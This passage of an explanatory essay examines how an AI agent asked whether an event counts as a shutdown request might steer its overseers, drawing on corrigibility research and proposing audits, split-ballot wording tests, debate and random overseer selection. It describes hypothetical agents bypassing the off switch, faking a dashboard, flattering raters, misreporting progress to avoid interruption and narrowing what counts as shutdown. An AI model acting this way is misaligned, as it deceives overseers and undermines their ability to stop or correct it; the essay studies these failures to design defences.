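If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. The person refuses on version 1.0, because running the code there is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth +2 on average. The pair's expected payoff over all four combinations is $(-1+5)/4 = 1$.

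The person and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, so their expected payoff is $(3-1+0+5)/4 = 7/4$. No other pair of policies does as well. So an assistant that shares the person's goals, working with a perfectly rational person, bypasses the off switch half the time.

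Something similar could happen in Case X if the overseer knows why the operators paused five instances and the agent knows what the other seven are doing. The agent might treat some pauses as maintenance and ask only about the rest. In a log, this would look much like an agent avoiding questions because it expected to dislike the answers.

If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, the pair would run only compatible code and get an expected value of $(3+5)/4 = 2$. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that if an agent can communicate everything it has observed, always deferring to the human is among the best policies.

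Smaller improvements can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the person knows only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks. When the person knows the full number, the best policy is to run one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which giving the assistant one more possible message makes it switch from always asking to almost never asking. A company that adds a field to its agent's query form therefore can't assume that the agent will consult people more.

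Garber and colleagues argue that this matters even though both players get the highest payoff available, because the payoff function may not capture everything people care about. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

### Hiding information to be helpful

An agent that shares its overseer's goals may still have reasons to control what the overseer sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) identifies three incentives for such an agent to choose actions that give a human less information than otherwise equivalent actions would.

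One reason for an agent to steer answers is to pass on something it knows. For example, when a user asks for a list of available versions of a software package, an assistant might hide the ones that won't work with the user's other software. If the user knows the assistant does this, the shorter list is more informative than the full one.

An assistant may also withhold information to make a decision easier. Suppose a person must choose between two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary identifies only the better setting, which is worth 4 on average. In the model, people are more likely to choose correctly when the options are further apart in value. At one level of rationality, the person's choice is worth about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant withholds the manual.

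The remaining incentive is the closest to a shutdown query. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers in a cluster, both built for ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose between one of these and a machine built for graphics processors. To learn which kind the user prefers, it makes one of the two computers look like a graphics machine and watches which one the user picks. Similarly, the database agent could show overseers a false dashboard on which the storage-buying script was spending heavily, to see whether they would stop it. The agent would be trying to learn their true preferences, as a direct learner should, but it would be deceiving them to do so.

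This incentive disappears if the user can tell the assistant what they prefer, as does the incentive to hide incompatible software if the assistant can tell the user what it knows. Emmons and colleagues caution that communication takes time and effort, and that people and AI systems may misunderstand each other. The incentive to simplify decisions can exist even when neither side has private information. In their experiments with a simulated shopper, hiding products let the assistant convey what it knew but destroyed information that only the shopper had. The assistant's incentive to interfere was stronger when it had more private information.

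### Ignoring its own influence

The agent could also keep its ordinary goal and plan as though it couldn't affect the request. This is causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt write as choosing the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R^N \mid \mathrm{do}(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R^S \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)].$$

$R^N$ is the reward for normal work, $R^S$ is the reward for shutting down, and $H=1$ means that nobody requests shutdown. As in the obedience condition, $\mathrm{do}$ sets the request from outside.

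Causal indifference fixes the problem that utility indifference had in Case X, where counting pauses as requests removed the worlds with pauses from the agent's calculation. Under causal indifference, the agent keeps those worlds and supposes that no request is in force in them. It carries on through the pause, so its task term is 8.8 under either classification. The shutdown term doesn't depend on the classification either, because the agent calculates it by supposing that a request has come from outside. The agent therefore has no preference between the answers to Case X.

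Unlike utility indifference, causal indifference also gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown. In the earlier example, the agent has a 90% chance of stopping every delegated job, and stopping them all is worth 1. The agent therefore values shutdown at 0.9 from the start, and would give up normal work worth as much as 0.1 to make sure that the jobs stop.

This gives the agent a new reason to steer the answer in Case Y, although that is an inference from the formula, not a result Carey and Everitt state. If the overseer rules that stopping the twelve instances is enough, the shutdown term rises from 0.9 to 1 without any work on the jobs. This agent therefore prefers the lenient answer from its first day, not only after a request. A heavier penalty makes the problem worse. Carey and Everitt's proof uses a penalty of $k$ for failing to shut down, with $k$ large enough to guarantee obedience.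 A lenient ruling is then worth $0.1k$, which equals the value of a full week's work when $k=100$.

Builders could try to remove this stake too. Causal indifference is a kind of path-specific objective, which makes an agent ignore some of the routes by which its actions could affect its reward. Builders could make the agent also ignore the route from its wording to the overseer's answer. The agent would then plan as though the overseer would give the same answer however it asked. It would have no reason to choose loaded wording, but no reason to choose clear wording either, so some other part of its objective, such as a preference for short messages, would determine the wording.

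The same problem affects the shutdown request itself. Carey and Everitt point out that a causally indifferent agent has no incentive to inform the human properly. In their example, an agent's normal task rewards it for manipulating an operator, and a manipulated operator may not request shutdown when they want it. The agent manipulates the operator for the task reward, not to prevent the request, but the operator still ends up worse off on average than if the agent had shut down. The database agent might similarly tell everybody that a file transfer is nearly finished so that they stop interrupting it, and an overseer who believed this might not look closely enough to see that the agent needed to be stopped.

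Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference can produce an agent that meets all their conditions for human control. But the proof assumes that the indifferent agent's best policy keeps the human vigilant, and these examples give reason to doubt that it does.

### An answer in an envelope

An agent can't steer an answer that is already settled. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. An agent whose goal is whatever somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago can only find out what was written. If its goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the goal itself. If its goal is whatever the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it can still put a note inside, but that doesn't change what would have been there otherwise.

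They show how to convert any learning process into this last kind. The builders choose a default policy $\pi$, and the agent adopts the goal that the process would have reached if the agent had followed that policy. In an environment $\mu$, the probability of a reward function $R$ is

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

The histories on the right are the ones the default policy would produce, so the agent's real actions don't affect the result. The comparison agent in the gridworld with the two parents worked this way. Its default policy was to walk straight to the mother.

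For Case X, the default might be to send a fixed message to a named overseer at nine on Monday morning. The agent's goal would depend on how that overseer would reply to the fixed message, so the agent would gain nothing by writing a more persuasive one. But somebody has to write the fixed message, and if wording matters as much as in the earlier example, that person has a large influence on the definition. Most companies would rather give that influence to an employee than to the agent.

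The company also loses the ability to change its mind. Suppose the overseer says on Wednesday that Monday's answer was a mistake. For this agent, Wednesday's statement matters only as evidence of what the overseer would have said on Monday, and it may be poor evidence. Armstrong and colleagues accept that designs like this require people to work out a great deal rigorously in advance, but the database agent asks questions because its builders couldn't do that.

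Choosing when to seal the envelope is difficult too. Two years ago, the engineers would have written "process P", which doesn't settle what to do about twelve instances. It doesn't help to ask what they would say today if they had never switched the agent on, because there would be no instances or delegated jobs to ask about. The builders could choose a later date, such as the moment before the agent sends its query, but by then the overseers would have read two years of its reports. For Case X, there may be no date early enough to exclude the agent's influence and late enough to get an answer about the system that actually exists.

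### Approval for actions the agent didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses feedback tampering by agents that learn from people's ratings. In its example, a personal assistant regularly asks how satisfied its user is and gradually makes the user easier to satisfy.

One proposed remedy separates what the agent does from what people rate. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a person to rate the other. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely, while the executed action has no direct effect on its own score.

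Suppose the database agent can either send an honest report or flatter its overseer. The overseer would rate the report 1 and the flattery 0, but flattery puts the overseer in a good mood. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent currently flatters. The table shows the average rating each action receives.

| Training method and effect of flattery | Honest report | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, adds 5 to every rating | 1 | 5 |
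| Decoupled approval, adds 5 to every rating | $1+5p$ | $5p$ |
| Decoupled approval, adds 5 only to ratings of flattery | 1 | $5p$ |

Ordinary training rewards flattery because the agent gets the improved rating exactly when it flatters. In the second row, the good mood raises both ratings equally, so the honest report is still rated 1 higher for any value of $p$. Uesato and colleagues prove more generally that if tampering adds the same amount to every rating, it has no effect on the average training update for their policy-gradient method.

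In REALab, a simulated 3D environment for studying tampering, standard algorithms learned to tamper, while agents trained with decoupled approval avoided it and still did the task well. The ratings included no special penalty for tampering, but they came from an accurate automatic signal, not from people. The method can also be sensitive to its details. A second version, based on Q-learning, updates some actions more often than others and can converge on tampering unless this is corrected.

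Steering on shutdown questions wouldn't usually raise every rating equally. If the agent persuades an overseer that its delegated jobs are like contractors, the overseer will probably rate "leave the jobs running" higher and "stop the jobs" lower. In the simple case in the last row of the table, training makes flattery rarer if the agent flatters less than 20% of the time, but more common if it flatters more often than that. The method might therefore keep an honest agent from learning to steer, yet strengthen a habit of steering that an agent had learned elsewhere.

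Decoupled approval is also myopic, meaning the agent considers only the approval for its next action. It therefore has no reason to win an overseer's trust on Monday to get an easier ruling on Thursday. But the overseer then has to judge each action's long-term consequences, and Uesato and colleagues assume that the overseer knows the environment well enough to do this. In Case Y, the overseer would have to know what the delegated jobs were going to do, and the agent may be the only source of that information.

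### Outranking or forbidding the incentive

Another approach leaves the agent with some reason to steer people but gives it stronger reasons to do other things. Nayebi proposes an agent with five ranked rewards, the top one being +1 for waiting for the human's decision and −1 for acting or switching off without one. The weights are far enough apart that no amount of useful work can make up for failing to wait. This agent would therefore wait even in Garber and colleagues' games, where an agent that only maximised the shared payoff would sometimes act without waiting.

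This largely settles whether the agent asks, but not whom it asks or how. The honesty reward still lets the agent give either true description of Case Y. Nayebi argues that a separate low-impact reward blocks true statements that mislead people into irreversible outcomes. That may not work for questions about what shutdown means, because the reward checks, among other things, whether the agent has changed the chance of reaching a shutdown state. If the overseer agrees that stopping twelve instances counts as shutdown, and the check uses that definition, it will record a successful shutdown even though the script is still buying storage.

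The design also conflicts with a conservative default. An agent that stopped all twelve instances in Case X before anyone had confirmed that the pause was a request would lose as much of its top reward as one that continued without approval. Nayebi doesn't present the framework as a ready-made solution for current language models.

Carey and Everitt's algorithm rules out these failures by maximising reward subject to their three conditions. This is circular because the agent must know people's values to check the conditions, but it is meant to learn those values from people's instructions.

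Carey and Everitt suggest several methods that might approximate the conditions without full knowledge of those values. AI advisers could debate a plan's merits, and builders could train the agent to explain the consequences of its plans. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could help detect lies. Builders could also encourage caution by rewarding the agent for keeping its effects small or reversible. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to be inadequate, because vigilance has to hold with probability one.

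### What counts as a person, a question or an answer?

These designs all depend on a person's answer, request or rating, so their builders have to define those things in terms of the agent's world model. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that in their own example, where a process learns by "asking a parent", somebody has to define "asking" and "parent", but they leave that problem aside.

An ontological shift can break these definitions just as it broke "process P". Suppose the engineers defined an overseer as anybody with an account on the operations team, and an answer as a reply from such an account. Two years later, the team uses a program that drafts its replies. During the day, somebody glances at each draft before sending it, but at night the program sends them by itself. It is then unclear whether a reply sent at night is a person's answer. The agent could ask a person, but then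 it would have to know what counts as a person answering. It may also have a reason to prefer one answer. If the program nearly always replies "not a request", the plain maximiser does better when the program counts as an overseer.

A shift like this can also disable a safeguard without anybody noticing. Causal indifference covers only the variable that the builders labelled as the request. If that is still "stop signal sent to process P", the agent is indifferent to a signal that nobody can send any more, but not to the pauses that operators use. An assistance-game agent might treat the program's replies as evidence of what a human wants, and decoupled approval might train an agent on ratings that no human gave.

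A discussion under Arbital's page on ambiguous inductions bears on how to escape this regress. The reader who thought the real issue was motivation wanted AI systems that respect people's preferences about when to ask for clarification. Someone objected that an AI still using induction to learn what a "user" is, or what a user wants, can't treat that problem as already solved every time it makes a basic induction. A later commenter agreed, adding that easier, earlier inferences can guide harder, later ones, but that designers must think carefully about how this bootstrapping works and how far to trust its lowest levels.

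Both sides seem right, but about different questions. Once the database agent knows who its overseers are, it can probably tell that they might disagree about Case X, so the main issue is whether it is motivated to ask them. But it first has to infer who its overseers are, and good motives don't ensure that it will infer this correctly.

Bootstrapping may still be enough in practice. An engineer typing at a console in the company's server room counts as a person giving an answer under any definition the builders could have meant. The agent could accept only answers like that when it asks who else counts as an overseer, and then ask the people on the resulting list about Case X. This would be slow and expensive, and it would work only while the company still had engineers who answered questions in person.

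## How can the questions be put so that steering is harder or shows?

None of these designs reliably removes the agent's stake in the answer, but the company can still decide how its people hear about an ambiguous case. In the examples so far, the database agent chose the cases, wrote the question, described the facts, picked the overseer and acted on the reply. The company can give most of these jobs to someone else. Where it can't, the agent can leave records for someone else to check.

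### Choosing the cases

An agent that chooses its own cases can ask about a run of harmless evening pauses and never mention a full stop ordered at noon. One way round this is to ask people about invented cases before the agent starts work. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built an early system of this kind, called ReQueST. A program generates imaginary episodes of behaviour, a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the labels train the reward model that the agent will later follow. As with decoupled approval, people judge actions that the agent hasn't taken. The program looks for four kinds of episode:

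- those on which several versions of the reward model disagree most;
- those the model rates highest, in case it is wrong about them;
- those it rates lowest, so that people can confirm they are unsafe;
- those least like anything the user has labelled before.

The second kind matters most for steering. For the database agent, these would be the events it is most sure it may keep working through, which it would otherwise have little reason to ask about.

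Reddy and colleagues used simulated users. In their navigation task, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state and the agent never entered one, while agents trained by the comparison methods failed 75% of the time. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) then tried the method with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Their agent had to collect apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that a program could learn to imitate it, and another 10 hours rating episodes the program generated. Training this agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and nearly all of those falls were the contractors' own.

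Language models now make it easier to come up with cases. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, gave a model two competing rules and asked for situations that comply with one and break the other. Given the rules "a stop signal to any one instance counts" and "only a stop signal to all twelve counts", a model should produce a case much like Case X. In *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (2026), GPT-5.5 proposed scenarios for software designs, so that a person only had to classify them. Twenty scenarios were enough to recover the intended design in most variants but not all. In one course-management system, the model never proposed the case of an unregistered user trying to enrol.

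If a separate program generates the cases, the agent can no longer pick the ones that suit it. But the program can't generate a case it has no way to represent. ReQueST, for example, builds its episodes from a learned model of the environment, and two years ago any such model would have contained a single process P, with no way to pause five-twelfths of it. The company would therefore have to repeat the exercise whenever the agent's structure changed.

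### Looking for questions the agent didn't ask

Somebody also has to check whether the agent failed to ask about real events that it should have raised. Suppose these omissions make up 5% of the events in its log. If an auditor draws 60 events at random, the chance of missing every omission is $0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$, so the auditor finds at least one about 95% of the time. If omissions make up only 1% of the log, the auditor has about a 45% chance of finding one with 60 events and needs roughly 300 for a 95% chance.

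Pauses may be much rarer than that. If the log holds 100,000 events a year and ten of them are pauses the agent should have raised but didn't, a random sample of 60 has less than a 1% chance of including any of the ten. The auditor would do better to sample only from events in which a person stopped, paused or restricted something. If there are 200 of those, including the same ten, a sample of 60 has about a 97% chance of including at least one of the ten.

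The auditor also has to recognise the omission. In Anthropic's experiment on approval fatigue, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. An auditor who was equally inattentive would notice a 5% omission rate in a sample of 60 only about a third of the time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Here, somebody could slip a few obvious shutdown requests into the sample and count how many the auditor picks out.

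An audit can also change what the agent does. In the earlier calculation with a permissive default, saying nothing was worth 4 to the plain maximiser and asking was worth 1.6. If the auditor checks 30% of the relevant events and always recognises an omission, a penalty of more than 8 for each omission found makes asking the better choice for the agent. But a large penalty also encourages the agent to ask about everything, which would tire its overseers.

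All of this depends on the log, which the agent may write in its own concepts. An entry such as "capacity reduced by five" doesn't show that a person halted anything, and two events that aren't distinguished in the agent's model will look the same. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking an agent's summaries against raw records of its actions. For Case X, a better record would be the operators' own command history, which the agent doesn't write. But if an operator stops the agent by cancelling its password, the entry won't look like a pause, and an auditor searching for stop signals would miss it.

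### Writing the question

If an employee writes the question, the agent can't choose the wording, but the employee's wording may also push people towards an answer. Survey researchers test for this with a split ballot, which randomly assigns people to one of two versions of a question. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* describes a 1941 example in which Donald Rugg asked half his sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. Seventy-five percent of the first group would "not allow" the speeches, but only 54% of the second would "forbid" them.

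For Case Y, the company could ask 100 people "Is the agent shut down?" and another 100 "Is any part of the agent still running?" Suppose 62% of the first group and 44% of the second give the answer that means "shut down". The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{100} + \frac{0.44 \times 0.56}{100}} \approx 0.069.$$

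The gap of 0.18 is therefore about 2.6 standard errors. If the wording made no difference, a gap this large would appear only about once in a hundred tries, so the wording is almost certainly affecting some of the answers. The company shouldn't treat either percentage as the overseers' real view.

Wording effects vary a lot in size. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that 51% of Americans favoured letting doctors "give terminally ill patients the means to end their lives", while 44% favoured letting them assist in "committing suicide". *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, by Barber, Gordon and colleagues, reports an experiment on ballot measures in which wording shifted responses by 5 to 8 percentage points and affected the least informed people most. This is a bad sign for Case Y, where few overseers will know much about delegated jobs. In a 2026 poll on immigration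 and transgender rights, Strength In Numbers found swings of up to 60 points between versions of the same broad question. But a 1989 repeat of the forbid-or-allow experiment, about a speech by a communist, found almost no gap (34% and 35%), and Frankovic considers double-digit gaps the exception.

A test with 200 people will therefore miss many wording effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 7 points, the company would need about 800 people per version. Few companies have even 200 employees who could act as overseers, so most of the people in such a test would be outsiders.

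A gap between the answers to two versions of a question also doesn't show which version is flawed. Pew Research Center found that support for military action in Iraq fell from 68% to 43% when the question mentioned that thousands of American troops might become casualties, which was relevant information. If only one description of Case Y mentions that the script is still spending money, the remedy is to include that fact in both.

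The list of answers needs the same care. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Of those who chose from a list of five options that included the economy, 58% picked it, but only 35% of those who answered in their own words named it. In the open version, 43% gave an answer that wasn't on the list, compared with 8% of those who saw the list. A list that offers "restart now" and "restart after maintenance" could similarly keep people from calling the event a shutdown. The company could first ask a few people an open question and build the list from their replies, as survey researchers sometimes do.

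The standard precaution against question-order effects is to give different people the questions in different orders. In December 2008, 88% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going if they had just rated President Bush, compared with 78% otherwise. Order doesn't always matter, though. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, found no effect in an experiment that asked 874 Germans about political solidarity. Pew Research Center points out that randomising the order spreads the bias evenly without removing it. If three overseers each receive the statements about Case Y in a different order, the agent can't choose the sequence, but whatever came first may still influence each overseer's answers.

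Dong and colleagues' method helps to show what kind of uncertainty lies behind a divided vote. They ask each person two questions about every case, whether the rule permits it and whether the rule prohibits it. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, $q$ for the first answer and $q'$ for the second, each person's judgement is

$$x = \frac{q + (1 - q')}{2}.$$

If $\bar{x}$ is the average over everybody, the ambiguity of the case is $4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})$, which runs from 0 (full agreement) to 1. For Case X, the questions would be whether the definition counts the pause as a request and whether it rules the pause out. Suppose half the overseers say the definition counts the pause and the other half say it rules the pause out. The ambiguity is 1, and all of it comes from disagreement between people. If every overseer says no to both questions, each has $x = 0.5$ and the ambiguity is still 1, but all of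 it comes from individuals who can't tell. Somebody with authority has to choose between two views in the first situation, while in the second the definition doesn't cover pauses and the company has to write a new one.

These tests don't detect a mistake that both versions share. If both questions about Case Y state that the delegated jobs "will finish by themselves", 80% of each group might answer "shut down". That answer would look stable, but it would be wrong for most of those people because the storage-buying script never finishes.

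### What the overseer reads

The agent usually has to supply some of the facts, so the company can't remove it from this step altogether, but the company can let someone argue against it. In a procedure called debate, two AI advisers defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. For Case Y, one would argue that the delegated jobs are like contractors and the other that they are like a person's hands.

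Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate in experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technical subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

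This is encouraging, but less so than the 16-point rise suggests. Guessing would have been right half the time, and the debate group started well below that. Its final score was nine points higher than the other group's. The percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people, so that difference is only about 1.2 standard errors.

An earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), supports the same conclusion. People judged claims about COVID-19 with either a debate or a single adviser to help them. Those who held mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of single-adviser sessions. Of those who started with the right answer, about 13% switched after a debate and about 36% after hearing a single adviser. An overseer who hears only from the database agent is in the same position as the people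 with a single adviser.

Both experiments used questions with right answers. In Case Y, an overseer may know every fact and still have to choose a definition, so debate can't make the overseer more accurate in the same sense. It can ensure that anyone who hears the contractors comparison also hears the reply. But it won't help if neither adviser mentions the script, which could easily happen if both are copies of the database agent, since they would share its stake in the ruling and its beliefs about the world.

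Another approach is to tell overseers when and how the agent is trying to influence them. The notices that Smith and colleagues showed to chatbot users greatly reduced the chatbot's influence, but they relied on the chatbot writing down its tactic before each reply. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two people labelling the same 100 replies agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. A company that can't read its agent's plans therefore can't yet reproduce the result. Such notices also might not cover a true but one-sided comparison.

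For shutdown questions, the company could use a simpler display that shows how much the agent expects to gain from each answer. In Case X, the overseer would see 8.8 beside "not a request" and 8.0 beside "is a request". Builders could calculate these numbers from the agent's own objective without judging its prose. The overseer would then know which way to expect the agent to push, but not which fact was missing. The presentation would matter too. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people about an early version of their interface and found that participants read short tags beneath each reply but mostly ignored a permanent, detailed side panel. The researchers also worry that an interface with warnings might reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative system.

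Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before they see the agent's. This prevents the agent's suggestion from becoming the starting point and leaves a record of who changed their mind. The method suits Case X, because an operator can think about a maintenance pause unaided. In Case Y, somebody has to describe the delegated jobs first, and the first view will depend on that description. A colleague could provide the description, though *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order* notes that answers can also depend on who presents the questions.

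### Who answers

In the earlier example, the agent raised its expected value from 8.48 to 8.72 by reading old emails and then choosing the operations manager over the security officer. If the company instead draws one of the two at random, the agent's expected value falls back to 8.48. The draw should come after somebody has fixed the wording, because otherwise the agent could still tailor its explanation to the person drawn.

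Mitchell and colleagues also advise against using overseers who benefit from approving. The operations manager probably shouldn't rule on Case X alone, since after a "yes" the manager would lose the whole service during every pause.

Using several overseers makes any one person's quirks matter less, but they should answer separately. When Carro and colleagues had people discuss a debate in small groups, accuracy stayed at about 62%. Combining individual answers by majority vote gave 62.5% accuracy, and giving confident people more weight gave 65.3%. The individuals were right about 61% of the time on their own, so most of the accuracy came from the debate and the voting added little.

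Results so far don't support replacing people with AI judges, though it would be cheaper. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate helped some AI judges, made others worse and left most about the same. When copies of one model discussed a case, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Dong and colleagues tried simulated people, but the ambiguity they measured this way correlated only moderately (0.48) with the ambiguity measured with real people. Simulated overseers could still help find cases worth asking real overseers about.

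A panel can't protect against an error that all its members share. If the same briefing misleads all three overseers about the script, their unanimous vote is no more reliable than one person's answer.

### When a ruling takes effect

An agent that acts on the first favourable reply can keep asking until it gets one, which made asking three overseers about Case X worth about 3.1 to the plain maximiser instead of 1.6. If the company fixes the panel at three and requires a majority, the chance of "not a request" is

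$$3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 + 0.4^3 = 0.352,$$

which makes asking worth about 1.4. The agent no longer gains from a larger panel.

The company can also treat a ruling as provisional until people have seen what follows from it. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* requires that answered queries let an AI work out what people want, and also that the user can confirm the result through further questions. An overseer who answers "yes" in Case X may not have realised how many other cases that settles. So before the ruling takes effect, the agent could predict how it would classify 20 new cases that somebody else had picked at random. If its reading differed from the overseers' in 10% of cases, at least one difference would appear about 88% of the time. (An agent could also predict one thing and do another, so the auditor would have to compare its predictions with its later behaviour.)

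Holding related rulings open together helps with the order problem in Case Y. The overseers would see the conflict among their three majority views before any of them became binding. They would still have to decide which view to give up.

A provisional period creates a new opportunity for manipulation, because the agent may benefit from delay. Under a permissive default, the plain maximiser keeps working until the panel decides, so it gains by supplying information slowly. Under a conservative default, the utility-indifferent agent collects its compensation while it waits. The company should therefore set the deadline. It should also make rulings lapse when the agent's structure changes, although the agent may be the first to detect the change.

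### Time and delay

These checks take different amounts of time. An audit of 60 events takes two hours at two minutes each. In Dong and colleagues' study, a participant took about 18 minutes to apply two rules to 20 cases and received $6. At that rate, having 30 people compare two definitions of a shutdown request would take nine hours in total and cost about $180. A split ballot with 200 people takes about 17 hours in total if each person needs five minutes to read about delegated jobs and answer. Hypothetical cases can take far longer. Rahtz and colleagues needed 170 hours for an agent that collected apples, although most of that went on building the simulated arena.

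Most of this procedure would be absurd for a single maintenance pause, where carrying on is worth 4 and a few idle days lose 1. But a definition also covers every later pause. At the earlier rate of one week in five, there would be about ten a year, so the answer decides what happens to work worth about 40. It makes sense to keep the full procedure for questions that change the definition and use a lighter one for ordinary permissions.

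These safeguards have drawbacks besides the time they take. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how carefully overseers work is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes. They also cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI.

In Case Y, delay is the larger problem, because the script keeps buying storage while a panel deliberates. So the company would have to ask its overseers about Case Y as a hypothetical, months before anyone needed the answer.
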